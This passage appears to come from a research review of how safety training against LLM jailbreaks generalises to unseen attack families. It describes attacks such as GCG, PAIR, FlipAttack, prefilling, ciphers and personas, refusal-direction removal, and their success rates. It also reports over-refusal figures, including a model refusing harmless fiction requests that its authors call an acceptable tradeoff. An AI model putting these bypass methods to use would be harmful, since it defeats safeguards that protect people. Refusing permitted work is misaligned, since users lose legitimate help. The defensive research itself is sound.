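The study found that a model that unlearns the steps for theft may also unlearn the steps for making a bomb, which it calls a ripple effect. With 100 training samples, unlearning cut the attack success rate on unseen harmful questions from over 70% to under 10%. The study included more than 100 experiments with several models, attacks and defences.

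"Unseen" describes the harmful questions, so the figure is mainly a result about new topics and doesn't show how well unlearning works against an unseen attack family. It is still surprising, because someone who forgot how to steal would still know how to build a bomb. The study suggests that harmful answers resemble one another in their wording, in some of their steps and in how the model represents them. If so, the model may have learned to avoid a certain kind of answer rather than forgotten each fact. Harmless questions that call for similar step-by-step answers could test this well, because a model that avoids the format should do worse on them too.

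### The case against a single refusal mechanism

Coalson and Hong argue that methods like ReFAT and DeepRefusal strengthen a model's existing refusal mechanism, when the real problem is that the model relies on only one. They call such a model "fail-open" because it complies when one part fails. A "fail-closed" model would still refuse.

Their training tries to build several mechanisms, one after another:

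1. Search for a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Remove that direction, and every direction found in earlier rounds, while the model processes harmful requests.
3. Train the model to refuse anyway, and to stay close to the original model on harmless requests, where nothing is removed.

After ten rounds, the training has removed ten directions together. The formula is the same as before, with one term for each direction:

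h′ = h − Σ (h · qᵢ) qᵢ

where the qᵢ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span all the directions found so far.

Coalson and Hong tested whether the directions worked separately in Llama-3 8B. Adding any one of five directions to the activations for harmless requests made the model refuse more than 20% of them, and three of the five made it refuse more than 90%. Removing all ten directions let through only 1% of plain harmful requests. When training removed only the newest direction in each round, the figure in the same test was 97%.

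The 1% is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because the last round of training uses exactly this removal. In a separate test, removing a single direction found by the same search method let through 17% of requests on Llama-3 8B, down from 93% before training. On three other models, it let through at most 1.5%. The new mechanisms are therefore much harder to disable, but removing a single direction still has a substantial effect on at least one model.

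### A common comparison

Coalson and Hong also compared their method with four others on five open models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows their results averaged over the models. FlipAttack, a simple encoding attack, reverses the order of the words in a request and tells the model to restore it.

| | No training | Recovery training | CAT | LAT | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
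| GCG | 44.2% | 17.3% | 6.0% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 1.7% |
| AutoDAN | 38.5% | 12.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Human-written templates | 20.2% | 6.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| FlipAttack | 39.4% | 16.5% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| Persuasion | 4.2% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| PAIR | 23.9% | 12.1% | 17.7% | 9.3% | 10.9% | 2.3% |
| Average of the six | 28.4% | 11.1% | 4.5% | 2.1% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
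| Over-refusal | 7.6% | 41.2% | 53.6% | 38.8% | 40.4% | 20.4% |

None of the methods used any of these attacks in training, yet most of them blocked all but a few percent of attempts for most attacks. This is far broader protection than R2D2 got from training on suffixes in HarmBench. GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR also ran directly against each defended model, so they could adjust to it, but they were not designed to exploit a particular defence.

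PAIR was the strongest attack against CAT, LAT and DeepRefusal. On Llama 2 7B, CAT raised PAIR's success rate from 11% to 31%. As with R2D2, this is probably because PAIR rewrites the request itself. Coalson and Hong give an example of a PAIR prompt requesting a fictional news article that could later serve as fake news. A model can resist every small perturbation of a plain request and still fail to recognize that a request like this is harmful.

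Fail-closed training did best against PAIR on all five models, but its overall lead over LAT was only 0.44 percentage points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). FlipAttack still succeeded 21.5% of the time against the fail-closed version of Gemma 2 9B, but never against the LAT version.

The comparison favours the new method in one respect. The training data contained no attack prompts, but Coalson and Hong used five of the six attacks, all except GCG, to choose the final version of each model. Training produced a version after every round, and they kept the one that did best under those attacks on 50 other requests.

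All five methods raised over-refusal considerably. The test used only 50 harmless requests per model, worded to sound harmful, and counted stock refusal phrases. Even so, the CAT models refused about half of these requests, so some of their resistance to attacks must come from general caution. Fail-closed training had the lowest over-refusal rate, helped by training data that included 200 other prompts from the same test.

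The poor average for recovery training comes mostly from Gemma 2 9B, where the training hardly worked and FlipAttack still succeeded 82% of the time. Coalson and Hong used this model to test their argument about relying on one mechanism. FlipAttack had reduced the activation of the refusal direction by 96.4%. When they restored the direction while the model wrote its answers, the attack's success rate fell to zero, but adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%. Refusal therefore depended on a single direction, at least for this model and this attack.

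### Where the protection ran out

Fail-closed training reduced the average success of prefilling, an attack family not used in the training, from 49.6% to 21.7% across the five models. Three models resisted prefilling almost completely, but on Llama-3 8B it still succeeded at least 83.5% of the time, whatever the length of the prefilled text. DeepRefusal without recovery examples left the same model similarly vulnerable, with prefilling succeeding 83.7% of the time. In both studies, therefore, removing refusal directions in training did not teach Llama-3 8B to stop an answer it had already begun.

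Coalson and Hong also found gaps in the protection, using an attack that sends up to 7,200 randomly altered versions of each request, for example with letters shuffled or capitalized.

| | No training | Recovery training | CAT | LAT | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 98% | 58% | 22% | 20% | 24% | 14% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 82% | 12% | 48% | 10% | 8% | 12% |

These reductions are large given how many attempts the attacker had, but every method left some requests vulnerable. The methods also ranked differently on the two models, so neither row is enough to tell which method is best.

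The tests provide little evidence about ciphers because these attacks rarely worked even before training. Coalson and Hong tried Base64, a letter-substitution cipher and requests with the vowels removed, and the average success rate fell from 1.3% to 0.1% with training. Coalson and Hong, Yu and colleagues, and Xie and colleagues report no tests against many-shot attacks.

### Adjusting attention heads

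*AttentionSwitch* makes a much smaller change to the model. It leaves all the weights alone and learns to turn up or down the output of about a fifth of the attention heads. For each selected head, at each position in the prompt, it multiplies the output by

α = 5^tanh(s)

where s is a score computed from the head's own activations at that position. Since tanh runs from −1 to 1, the multiplier runs from one fifth to five. Training chooses the heads and learns how to compute the scores at the same time, so as to make refusals likely for harmful prompts and normal answers likely for harmless ones. The multipliers apply only while the model reads the prompt, not while it writes the answer.

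The training set can be tiny. In the tests of generalization, the versions trained on plain requests, on human-written jailbreaks and on GCG suffixes each used only 15 harmful prompts and 15 harmless ones. Their rejection rates averaged 96% to 98% across nine kinds of prompt, but the variety was limited. Six of the nine are strings optimized with gradients, and the other three are plain harmful requests with no attack, human-written jailbreaks and PAIR. The tests included no ciphers, many-shot prompts or separate persuasion attacks.

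The undefended models already rejected 71% of the prompts, so a fairer measure is the share that got through, averaged here over the five models.

| Prompts tested | No defence | Trained on plain requests | Trained on human-written jailbreaks | Trained on GCG suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 9.6% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 42.8% | 5.6% | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| Optimized strings (six kinds) | 25.9% | 3.3% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
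| PAIR | 51.1% | 6.2% | 1.5% | 7.7% |

Training on suffixes cut PAIR's success by 85%, compared with 18% for R2D2 in HarmBench. Training on plain requests reduced the success of each of the three kinds of attack by a relative 87% or 88%. A general disposition to refuse would produce such even results. One possible reason is that the method can only strengthen or weaken what the model's attention heads already do, and has too few parameters to memorize particular attacks.

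Some of the protection still appears specific to the type of attack used in training. Training on human-written jailbreaks protected best against human-written jailbreaks, and training on suffixes protected best against optimized strings. Training on human-written jailbreaks also helped most against PAIR, which often uses similar fictional framings.

Over-refusal rates were between 10.3% and 11.4%, slightly above the undefended models' 8.6%. The test used harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to shoot a goal in football. It included no harmless requests with a suffix or inside a role-play.

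The attacks in the nine-part average did not adjust to the defence. In a separate experiment, the researchers ran GCG and PAIR directly against models defended by training on plain requests. The table shows how many attacks succeeded, again averaged over the five models.

| Attack | No defence | Defended, fixed attack | Defended, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 30.5% | 4.4% | 11.1% |
| PAIR | 51.1% | 6.2% | 18.5% |

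Letting the attacks adapt made them two and a half to three times as successful, and lowered the relative reduction in success rate to 64% for both. That reduction is an average, and it varied widely between models. Adaptive PAIR's success rate fell from 52.8% to 7.7% on Vicuna-13B, but only from 28.5% to 21.7% on Llama-3.1 8B.

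## Training on several attack families and testing on unseen ones

Mazeika and colleagues suggested training on several different attacks because R2D2 was weak against attacks that don't use suffixes. Other groups have since trained models on many kinds of attack at once. Larger training sets usually contain more kinds of attack, so it takes careful comparisons to tell whether variety matters more than the number of examples.

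### Plain requests, disguised requests and harmless look-alikes

The WildJailbreak dataset, introduced in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), gets its variety from jailbreak tactics that real users tried. GPT-4 listed the tactics in nearly 17,000 harmful prompts from two public logs of chatbot conversations. Merging duplicates left 5,688 tactics, such as opening with a content warning or treating the harm as a joke. Language models then rewrote plain harmful requests, using two to seven randomly chosen tactics each time.

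The dataset contains 262,000 prompts with suitable answers. Some prompts are harmful requests, either plain or disguised with these tactics. The others are harmless, either plain requests that sound dangerous or disguised ones that read like jailbreaks.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on ordinary instructions plus different parts of this dataset. The table shows how often each model complied with plain harmful requests from HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks from DAN (a separate collection) and new WildJailbreak attacks. The last two columns show how often each model refused harmless requests.

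| Safety data | Plain requests | DAN | WildJailbreak attacks | Over-refusal, plain | Over-refusal, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| *Harmful and harmless* | | | | | |
| Plain | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Disguised | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Both | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| *Harmful only* | | | | | |
| Plain | 5.0% | 49.3% | 58.2% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
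| Disguised | 32.1% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 54.8% |
| Both | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 54.4% |

Training on plain harmful requests nearly eliminated compliance with them but cut the success of WildJailbreak attacks by only 19%. Training on disguised requests carried over better, but the resulting model still complied with a fifth of plain harmful requests. This is surprising, because a model that can recognize a disguised harmful request should refuse a plain one more easily. Each kind of training seems to have taught the model to refuse partly based on a prompt's form.

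When trained only on harmful disguised prompts, the model blocked 99% of new WildJailbreak attacks, but it also refused more than half of the harmless prompts in the same style, and DAN attacks still succeeded 44.3% of the time. With the harmless look-alikes added, DAN's success rate fell to 16%. Without them, the model had probably learned to refuse the style, which doesn't help when an attack is written differently. The models trained with look-alikes may also have seen more safety data overall, which could account for some of the improvement.

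The model trained on harmful disguised prompts refused 7.2% of plain harmless requests, slightly less than the model trained without safety data, so testing on plain requests would not have revealed this problem.

The DAN prompts come from outside WildJailbreak, but they may not be an unseen attack family. WildJailbreak's tactics also come from jailbreaks that people wrote, so the two collections probably share many tactics. The result is still impressive, because a model trained on older, publicly available safety data that included DAN prompts let through 27.3% of DAN attacks, about twice as many as the model trained on all of WildJailbreak.

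Adding 2,000 WildJailbreak examples made the model much safer, but raising the average rate of appropriate responses above 95% took up to 60,000. This result doesn't separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more variety, because each new example also brings a new combination of tactics.

### Holding the number of examples fixed

In *TRIDENT* (2025), Wu, Mao and colleagues trained separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the same harmful requests, changing only the disguise. One set was in the past tense, one was rewritten with ReNeLLM, and one mixed six methods. ReNeLLM rewords or misspells a request and hides it inside another task, such as completing a program. The mixed set used the past tense, ReNeLLM, ciphers, code, rare languages and personas. The table shows how often each model gave an answer with the highest harm score.

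| Test | Before training | Past tense only | ReNeLLM only | Six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 41% | 12% | 20% | 3% |
| Personas | 44% | 49% | 36% | 9% |
| DAN | 49% | 30% | 26% | 20% |
| JailbreakV, a mixed collection | 45% | 28% | 24% | 19% |

Training on past-tense attacks did not reduce the success of persona attacks. Training on the mixed set cut their success by 80%, but that set contained persona attacks, so this isn't generalization to an unseen family. On the two outside collections, training on the mixed set was only five or six percentage points better than training on ReNeLLM alone.

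The mixed set also gave the best protection against past-tense requests, although most of its examples used other methods. Variety may help a model learn what the disguises have in common. But Wu and colleagues kept a disguise in the mixed set only if it had got past the original model's refusals, and they describe no such filter for the other two sets. The mixed set may therefore have had harder examples as well as more varied ones.

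Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion with a stricter test in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*. They trained four Llama and Qwen models to prefer a safe answer over an unsafe one to the same attack. The models themselves generated the unsafe answers. The researchers then tested the models on harmful topics and attack styles absent from the training data.

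About 2,000 training examples produced most of the improvement on three of the four models, and training on the full set lowered attack success by 10 to 30 percentage points. The researchers also varied the number of attack styles in training from one to twelve. Adding styles helped in some cases, but not significantly, and the number of examples had a stronger effect. The researchers note that this contrasts with what Mazeika and colleagues had suggested.

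The training and test styles were not fully separate. The training data included ReNeLLM prompts built around LaTeX and Python, and the test included a ReNeLLM prompt built around a teacher. The training data also included DeepInception's fictional stories, which somewhat resemble DAN's personas. If a few training styles were already close to the test styles, adding more would make little difference. The result is better evidence about transfer among fluent, template-based attacks than about transfer from those attacks to ciphers or suffixes.

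Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also advise against mixing safe data with the unsafe examples, but the WildJailbreak results suggest the opposite. The team's own results also give some reason to doubt the advice. After training on 50,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35% of harmless requests on one test and 70% on a harder version. Qwen-2.5-72B's refusals did not rise this way even with 100,000 examples, so the effect depends on the model.

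### New attacks as combinations of old skills

Counting techniques may be a better way to measure attack variety than counting attack styles, because two styles can share most of their techniques. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) count techniques, which they call skills, in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*. They propose that new jailbreaks are largely new combinations of skills from earlier ones. For example, a fake academic purpose appears in both the persuasion prompts of Zeng and colleagues and a later automated attack, AutoDAN-Turbo.

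Their automated pipeline extracted 16,901 skills from 32 attack papers published between November 2022 and November 2024. Many were similar, so the researchers compressed them into a "jailbreak dictionary" of about 397 basic skills, which a language model named and described. They built the dictionary only from attacks from before 15 August 2024 and used later attacks as the test.

The method represents each skill in a later attack as a weighted sum of a few basic skills. In the standard form of sparse dictionary learning, every skill is a list of numbers, and the program looks for the weights w that minimize

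‖v − Σ wᵢ dᵢ‖² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

where v is the new skill and the dᵢ are the basic skills in the dictionary. The first term is the error in the reconstruction. The second penalizes large weights and pushes most of them to zero, which is what makes the sum "sparse". The number λ sets the balance between the two.

Here is an invented example with three basic skills: claiming authority (1, 0, 0), asking for code (0, 1, 0) and using a cipher (0, 0, 1). Suppose a new skill is (0.6, 0.7, 0.1). Then

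0.6 × claiming authority + 0.7 × asking for code = (0.6, 0.7, 0)

which misses the new skill by only 0.1. A sparse solution would use weights close to these and leave out the cipher.

According to the project's outline of *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, each skill from later attacks could be described using only about five to seven basic skills from a dictionary. The descriptions improved as the dictionary covered more of the earlier attacks, until the improvement levelled off. Dabas and colleagues see this as a sign that new attacks contain less and less that is new, but the levelling off could also mean that the dictionary had reached the limit of what it could describe.

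Their defence, Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT), applies combinations of basic skills to harmful requests and trains the model on the results. One combination pairs a request for working code with a story about the user's authority. On Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B, ASCoT reduced harmful answers to unseen attacks, including multi-turn ones, and kept over-refusal low. The ASCoT model resisted most of the tested attack families better than OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, and had a similar rate of over-refusal.

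Dabas and colleagues also compared skill coverage with data quantity. They conclude that covering more skills matters most for resisting new attacks, and that adding data alone is not enough. Training on combinations of more skills was also important for resisting complex attacks.

This result seems to contradict Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, possibly because the two studies varied different things. Going from one template to twelve may add few new skills if the templates overlap, while a dictionary of hundreds of skills removes the overlap in advance. WildJailbreak is closer to ASCoT than to a set of templates, since its prompts also combine several tactics at random. That may be why it protected so well against DAN.

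### From explaining an attack to stopping it

Training a model on earlier skills won't necessarily stop a new attack, even if those skills explain it. The dictionary measures how well old techniques can describe a new one, but a defence depends on how the model responds to the prompt.

Kim and colleagues' patch against unfinished sentences is a counterexample. Their training data included prompts ending with words that introduce an example, so a dictionary built from the same data would explain that attack perfectly, but the patch made little difference against it.

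A model that recognizes each part of an attack may also fail to recognize the parts in combination. A dictionary of 397 skills allows about 79,000 pairs, which a developer could cover fairly well in training. But it allows about 5 trillion combinations of six skills, and training can include only a tiny fraction of them. Protection against the rest depends on whether the model can generalize from the combinations it was trained on.

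The dictionary might also be flexible enough to explain almost anything. It has hundreds of skills and can combine several in each sum, so it could perhaps describe the techniques in ordinary harmless prompts just as well. Testing it on such prompts would show how specific the good fit is to jailbreaks.

The ASCoT results therefore matter more for the defence than how well the dictionary explains later attacks. The most direct evidence is the finding about coverage, which links the number of skills in training to protection against later attacks. A more direct test would check whether ASCoT most reduced the later attacks that the dictionary explained best.

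The split by date resembles a developer's situation, since developers can train only on attacks that already exist. But it is an easier test than leaving out a whole family, because a later attack can be a variant of an older one, and the paper's hypothesis implies that most are. The split also provides little evidence of how a model would handle a rare attack that uses a new skill.

### Letting a model find the attacks

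Developers can also get a variety of attacks by training a model to find ones that work. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to rewrite harmful requests so that Llama-3.1-8B would answer them. They gave it no example jailbreaks. They then trained Llama to refuse the successful rewrites and tested it on five other attacks.

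Their main measure gives credit only for useful harmful answers:

score = (1 − r) × (c + s − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and c and s are ratings from 1 to 5 of how convincing and how specific the answer is. A refusal scores 0 and the most useful harmful answer scores 1. The table shows averages over two sets of 100 requests.

| Attack | Refusals before | Refusals after | Score before | Score after | Change in score |
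|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 29.5% | 68.0% | 0.564 | 0.216 | −62% |
| Persuasion | 17.5% | 45.0% | 0.559 | 0.270 | −52% |
| TAP | 35.5% | 58.5% | 0.538 | 0.270 | −50% |
| PAIR | 9.5% | 13.0% | 0.667 | 0.508 | −24% |
| Translation into rare languages | 73.0% | 73.0% | 0.066 | 0.097 | +48% |

The average score fell by 43.2%. As a control, the researchers repeated the training with PAIR attacks instead of the rewrites. This model resisted PAIR well but did worse on AutoDAN, TAP and persuasion, and its average score fell by only 28.6%. Even that figure overstates its protection against unseen attacks, because the average includes PAIR, which it was trained on. This is good evidence that the choice of training attacks matters when the method stays the same.

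It is less clear that the five attacks came from unseen families, because the attacker had learned, without any examples, to use fictional scenes, personas and academic settings, which are also common in the test attacks. Translation differs most from these techniques, and the training didn't help against it at all. PAIR's score fell mostly because the model's answers became less useful, as refusals barely increased. The model's score on a general conversation test also fell, from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10, so its harmful answers may have become less useful partly because it writes worse in general.

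The trained model answered all 100 ordinary harmless requests, but only 44.4% of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest, which are worded to sound dangerous. It answered 96% of the XSTest requests about the privacy of public figures, but only 16% of those about the privacy of fictional characters and 8% of those set in games or stories. Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that refusing fictional requests is an acceptable tradeoff because so many jailbreaks use fiction. But these results suggest that the model had learned to treat fiction itself as a reason to refuse. Its harmless training examples were ordinary instructions, which did nothing to discourage this.

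### Self-play

In self-play, the attacker and the defender learn together. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model to play both roles. As attacker, the model disguises harmful requests and rewrites harmless ones to look suspicious. As defender, it has to refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones. Another model judges the outcome.

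The researchers prove that if a simplified version of this game reaches equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy, the defender responds safely to every prompt. The proof assumes that a refusal scores zero and a harmful answer scores less. The defender can always get zero by refusing everything, so its equilibrium score is at least zero. If any prompt still drew a harmful answer, the attacker would gain by switching to it, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

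In theory, that covers unseen families too, but the attacker tries only the kinds of prompt a language model tends to write, and training may stop far from equilibrium. GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 known tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic 86.3% of the time. Self-play attacks were more varied, but still only about as diverse as an even mix of 4.6 tactics.

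The table shows the success rates of three outside attacks on Qwen2.5 models before and after self-play. X-Teaming is a multi-turn attack that a team of language models plans and carries out.

| Model size | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% | 88% → 62% |
| 7 billion | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 88% → 80% |
| 14 billion | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% | 76% → 66% |

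The training helped against all three, but X-Teaming still succeeded most of the time. Each training game was one prompt and one answer, so the defender was never trained against an attack spread over a conversation.

Liu and colleagues also trained the largest model against a fixed set of attacks. When both kinds of training included ordinary conversations, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 37.2% of the time after self-play, in which the attacker changes, and 50.5% of the time after training on the fixed set. DAN attacks succeeded about equally often (10.6% and 10.4%). Without the ordinary conversations, self-play also did better on DAN (4.0% against 12.2%), but both models became much worse at following general instructions.

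Self-play barely affected over-refusal, probably because the defender lost points for refusing disguised harmless requests. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B originally answered 92.4% of harmless XSTest requests, compared with about 95% after self-play and 0.4% after latent adversarial training (LAT). Coalson and Hong had measured much less over-refusal after LAT, so its side effects must depend heavily on the details of the training or the test.

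In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) train separate attacker and defender models because, they argue, a model that can write harmful attacks is not a safe defender. They also object to a zero-sum game, since the attacker could win just by making the defender write gibberish. Instead, they reward the attacker when the defender complies with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones. They report that their defender resists strong adaptive attacks better than earlier defended models. The method covers only natural-language attacks, and they suggest handling meaningless suffixes with a filter that detects improbable text.

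### Retraining a filter

The filter that Peng and colleagues retrained is an example of the opposite approach. The developer waits for an attack to appear, collects an example or two, and blocks everything similar as quickly as possible, rather than trying to anticipate new attacks.

The six strategies in Peng and colleagues' benchmark were PAIR, ReNeLLM, many-shot attacks, Crescendo, ciphers and Skeleton Key, in which the attacker asks the model to add warnings instead of refusing. For each strategy, a language model wrote 1,000 imitations of one successful example. They fine-tuned the filter, Llama Guard 2, on these imitations and an equal number of ordinary user messages.

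Most of the improvement came from the imitations. When the researchers repeated the original examples instead, the average success rate of the known attacks and variants was 12%. With 1,000 imitations per strategy, it was about 1.3%. Some imitations were flawed. One attempt at a cipher, for example, decoded to a muddled question about network access. Still, a large number of imperfect copies was enough to teach the filter each strategy.

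The 93.6% reduction applies only to variants of strategies the filter was trained on. For example, Peng and colleagues trained it on ReNeLLM prompts that ask for a completed table or program, then tested it on ones that ask for a completed paragraph. They also trained it on Skeleton Key prompts, then tested it on Skeleton Key prompts with an agreeable opening added. They could have tested an unseen family by training the filter on five strategies and testing it on the sixth.

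In another method from the study, a language model wrote text-matching rules to catch each example and its imitations. With one example per strategy, these rules cut the success of the known attacks more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants than the fine-tuned filter did.

Even a filter that generalized perfectly wouldn't show that the chat model had learned to refuse. An attack has to get past both, so

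success rate = share that passes the filter × share of those that the model answers

If a model would answer 60% of attacks and a filter lets through 5% of all attacks, the combined success rate is 3%, assuming the filter is equally likely to block attacks that would work on the model and attacks that wouldn't. The filter doesn't change the model, so the same attacks will still succeed 60% of the time for anyone who can use the model without the filter.

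A filter also has an easier task than a chat model. It only has to tell jailbreaks from ordinary messages, and very few ordinary messages are in Morse code or contain dozens of invented dialogues, so it can block an attack by its form without working out what the prompt asks for. Peng and colleagues set the filter's threshold to keep the refusal rate on ordinary messages the same, but they didn't test harmless requests written in the same forms as the attacks. A chat model that refused prompts because of their form would be less useful, as the refusals of fiction in *CHASE* show.

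### Leaving out one family at a time

Retraining a detector takes little compute, so researchers can easily leave an attack out of the training data and test whether the detector still catches it. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a detector that recognized persuasion prompts after training on PAIR alone, and another optimized attack after training on GCG alone. It needed examples of a similar type of attack, but not the exact one. This suggests that the training data mainly needs at least one attack from each broad group.

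*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) left out each attack family in turn when choosing its detector's alarm threshold. The detector's average F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was between 0.45 and 0.49, where 1 is perfect. Only the threshold depended on the other attacks, so some of the low score may come from the detector itself rather than from the missing family.

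More varied training data doesn't always help. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) compared guard models trained on all but one of several datasets with a combination of guards each trained on less varied data. The datasets covered different kinds of failure, such as jailbreaks and scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims). Varied training consistently improved detection of scheming, but for other kinds of failure it made no difference or made detection worse.

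*AttentionSwitch* comes close to this design for a chat model's own refusals, since it trained on one family at a time. Training on human-written jailbreaks alone did slightly better on average than training on all three groups of prompts together, so the extra variety brought no overall benefit. But three groups are too few to show what training on a wider range of families would do.

A full test would train one model on every family and then one more for each family left out, with the same number of examples each time. The protection that carries over to a missing family could then be measured as

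share carried over = relative reduction without the family / relative reduction with it

If training on all the attack families cut the success rate of encoding attacks by 90%, and training on all of them except encoding attacks cut it by 30%, a third of the protection would have carried over. None of the studies above reports this comparison for a chat model's own refusals across the main attack families.

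## Encoded and translated requests, and training models to reason about safety

Translating a harmful request or writing it in a cipher changes nearly all of the text but keeps the meaning, so a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests in general should refuse the new version whenever it understands it. But models learn to read many languages and some ciphers in pretraining, while their refusal examples are mostly in plain English, the mismatch Wei and colleagues described.

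*How Alignment Routes* (2026) looked for the cause inside three small models. It measured a signal of harmfulness in their activations and a component, the "gate", that helps turn this signal into a refusal. Writing the requests in a cipher weakened the signal by 66% in Qwen3-8B, 70% in Gemma-2-2B and 88% in Phi-4-mini. In Qwen3-8B it fell to less than half the average for harmless requests. The models mostly decoded the text or solved it as a puzzle, and seldom refused. In Phi-4-mini the signal rose above the level for harmless requests only in layers after the gate, so the model may have detected the harm too late for the gate to respond.

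A model could also behave less safely in a cipher because it does everything worse there. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) addresses this by measuring ability and safety together in a substitution cipher that the model can already work in. Ability carried over to the encoded text much better than safety did. The same was true of Gemini 3 Flash with FlipAttack's reversed text.

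### Refusals, failed decoding and poor answers

An encoded request can fail to get useful help with something harmful because the model refuses, fails to decode the request, or complies but answers poorly. Only a refusal suggests that safety training worked. This invented example shows the outcomes of 100 encoded requests.

| | Refuses | Fails to decode | Harmful but poor answer | Useful harmful answer |
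|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10 | 80 | 5 | 5 |
| Strong model | 10 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Strong model, patch A | 73 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Strong model, patch B | 3 | 70 | 9 | 18 |

The strong model gives twelve times as many useful harmful answers as the weak one, but the two look equally safe if only refusals are counted. Patch B only made the model worse at decoding, so an attacker could get around it with an easier cipher. It still looks as good as the other patch if only useful harmful answers are counted, since both give a relative reduction of 70%.

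A fairer measure leaves out the requests that the model could not decode:

compliance when decoded = harmful answers / (harmful answers + refusals)

This assumes that the model refuses only what it has decoded. The strong model complies with 90% of the requests it understands. Patch A lowers that to 27%, and patch B doesn't change it. The weak model complies with 50%.

The measure requires a separate test of decoding. Without that test, a low success rate is hard to interpret, as it was for GPT-3.5 Turbo on Base64. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) points out that ciphers suit such a test well because a correct decryption is one exact string, while the quality of a translation is partly a matter of opinion.

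### Stronger models read more ciphers

Failing to decode a harmful request protects a model by accident, and more capable models lose this protection. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* applied its 28 jailbreaks to multiple-choice questions, mostly in biology, and measured how much accuracy each Claude model lost. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Opus 4.6, with reasoning set to the maximum, lost 7.7%.

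Much of the difference came from how well the models could decode the requests. In transcripts from three models, accuracy correlated strongly (0.79) with successful decoding, and Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks based on role-play or inserted instructions reduced the larger models' accuracy by less than a tenth.

These figures measure the quality of answers, not how often the models refuse. But they imply that encoding attacks could work better on a new model than on its predecessor even if both refuse the same share of the requests they understand. A developer who saw only the attack success rate might conclude that safety training had got worse.

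The drop in accuracy also depends on the task. Across all the models, the jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that needed the least. A cipher therefore worsens the answer less for an attacker who wants a fact the model has memorized than for one who needs help with a hard problem.

### From English to other languages

At least one kind of safety training carries over well between languages. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained models to prefer non-toxic continuations over toxic ones, using 24,576 English prompts with one of each. They then gave the models prompts in 17 languages and generated 25 continuations of each prompt. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic.

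| Model | Before | After | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) | 46.8% | 3.9% | 92% |
| BLOOM (1.7 billion) | 45.6% | 6.3% | 86% |
| BLOOM (7.1 billion) | 49.2% | 14.5% | 71% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 55.5% | 21.4% | 61% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 64.2% | 20.1% | 69% |
| Aya-23 (8 billion) | 56.8% | 23.2% | 59% |

The larger models improved less, probably because Li and colleagues adjusted under 2% of those models' parameters but all of the smaller models' parameters. The training also made the generated text somewhat less fluent.

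Li and colleagues traced the transfer in mGPT to neurons that work in many languages. They treat part of each layer as a sum over its neurons:

output = Σ aⱼ vⱼ

Here aⱼ is how strongly neuron j responds to the text so far, and vⱼ is what it adds, which makes certain words more likely. They found 36 neurons out of 196,608 that responded to toxic prompts and promoted toxic words, often the same word in several languages. English training lowered these neurons' responses in all 17 languages. Turning the neurons down by hand, without any training, cut the average toxicity score from 0.175 to 0.032.

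This explanation predicts less transfer to languages that the model represents differently from English. To test this, Li and colleagues measured how well mGPT's activations could match a sentence with its English translation. Toxicity fell more in languages with better matches (a correlation of 0.73). Spanish, Dutch and other languages close to English improved most. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the least pretraining text, improved least. The study could not include rare languages because the toxicity scorer didn't support them.

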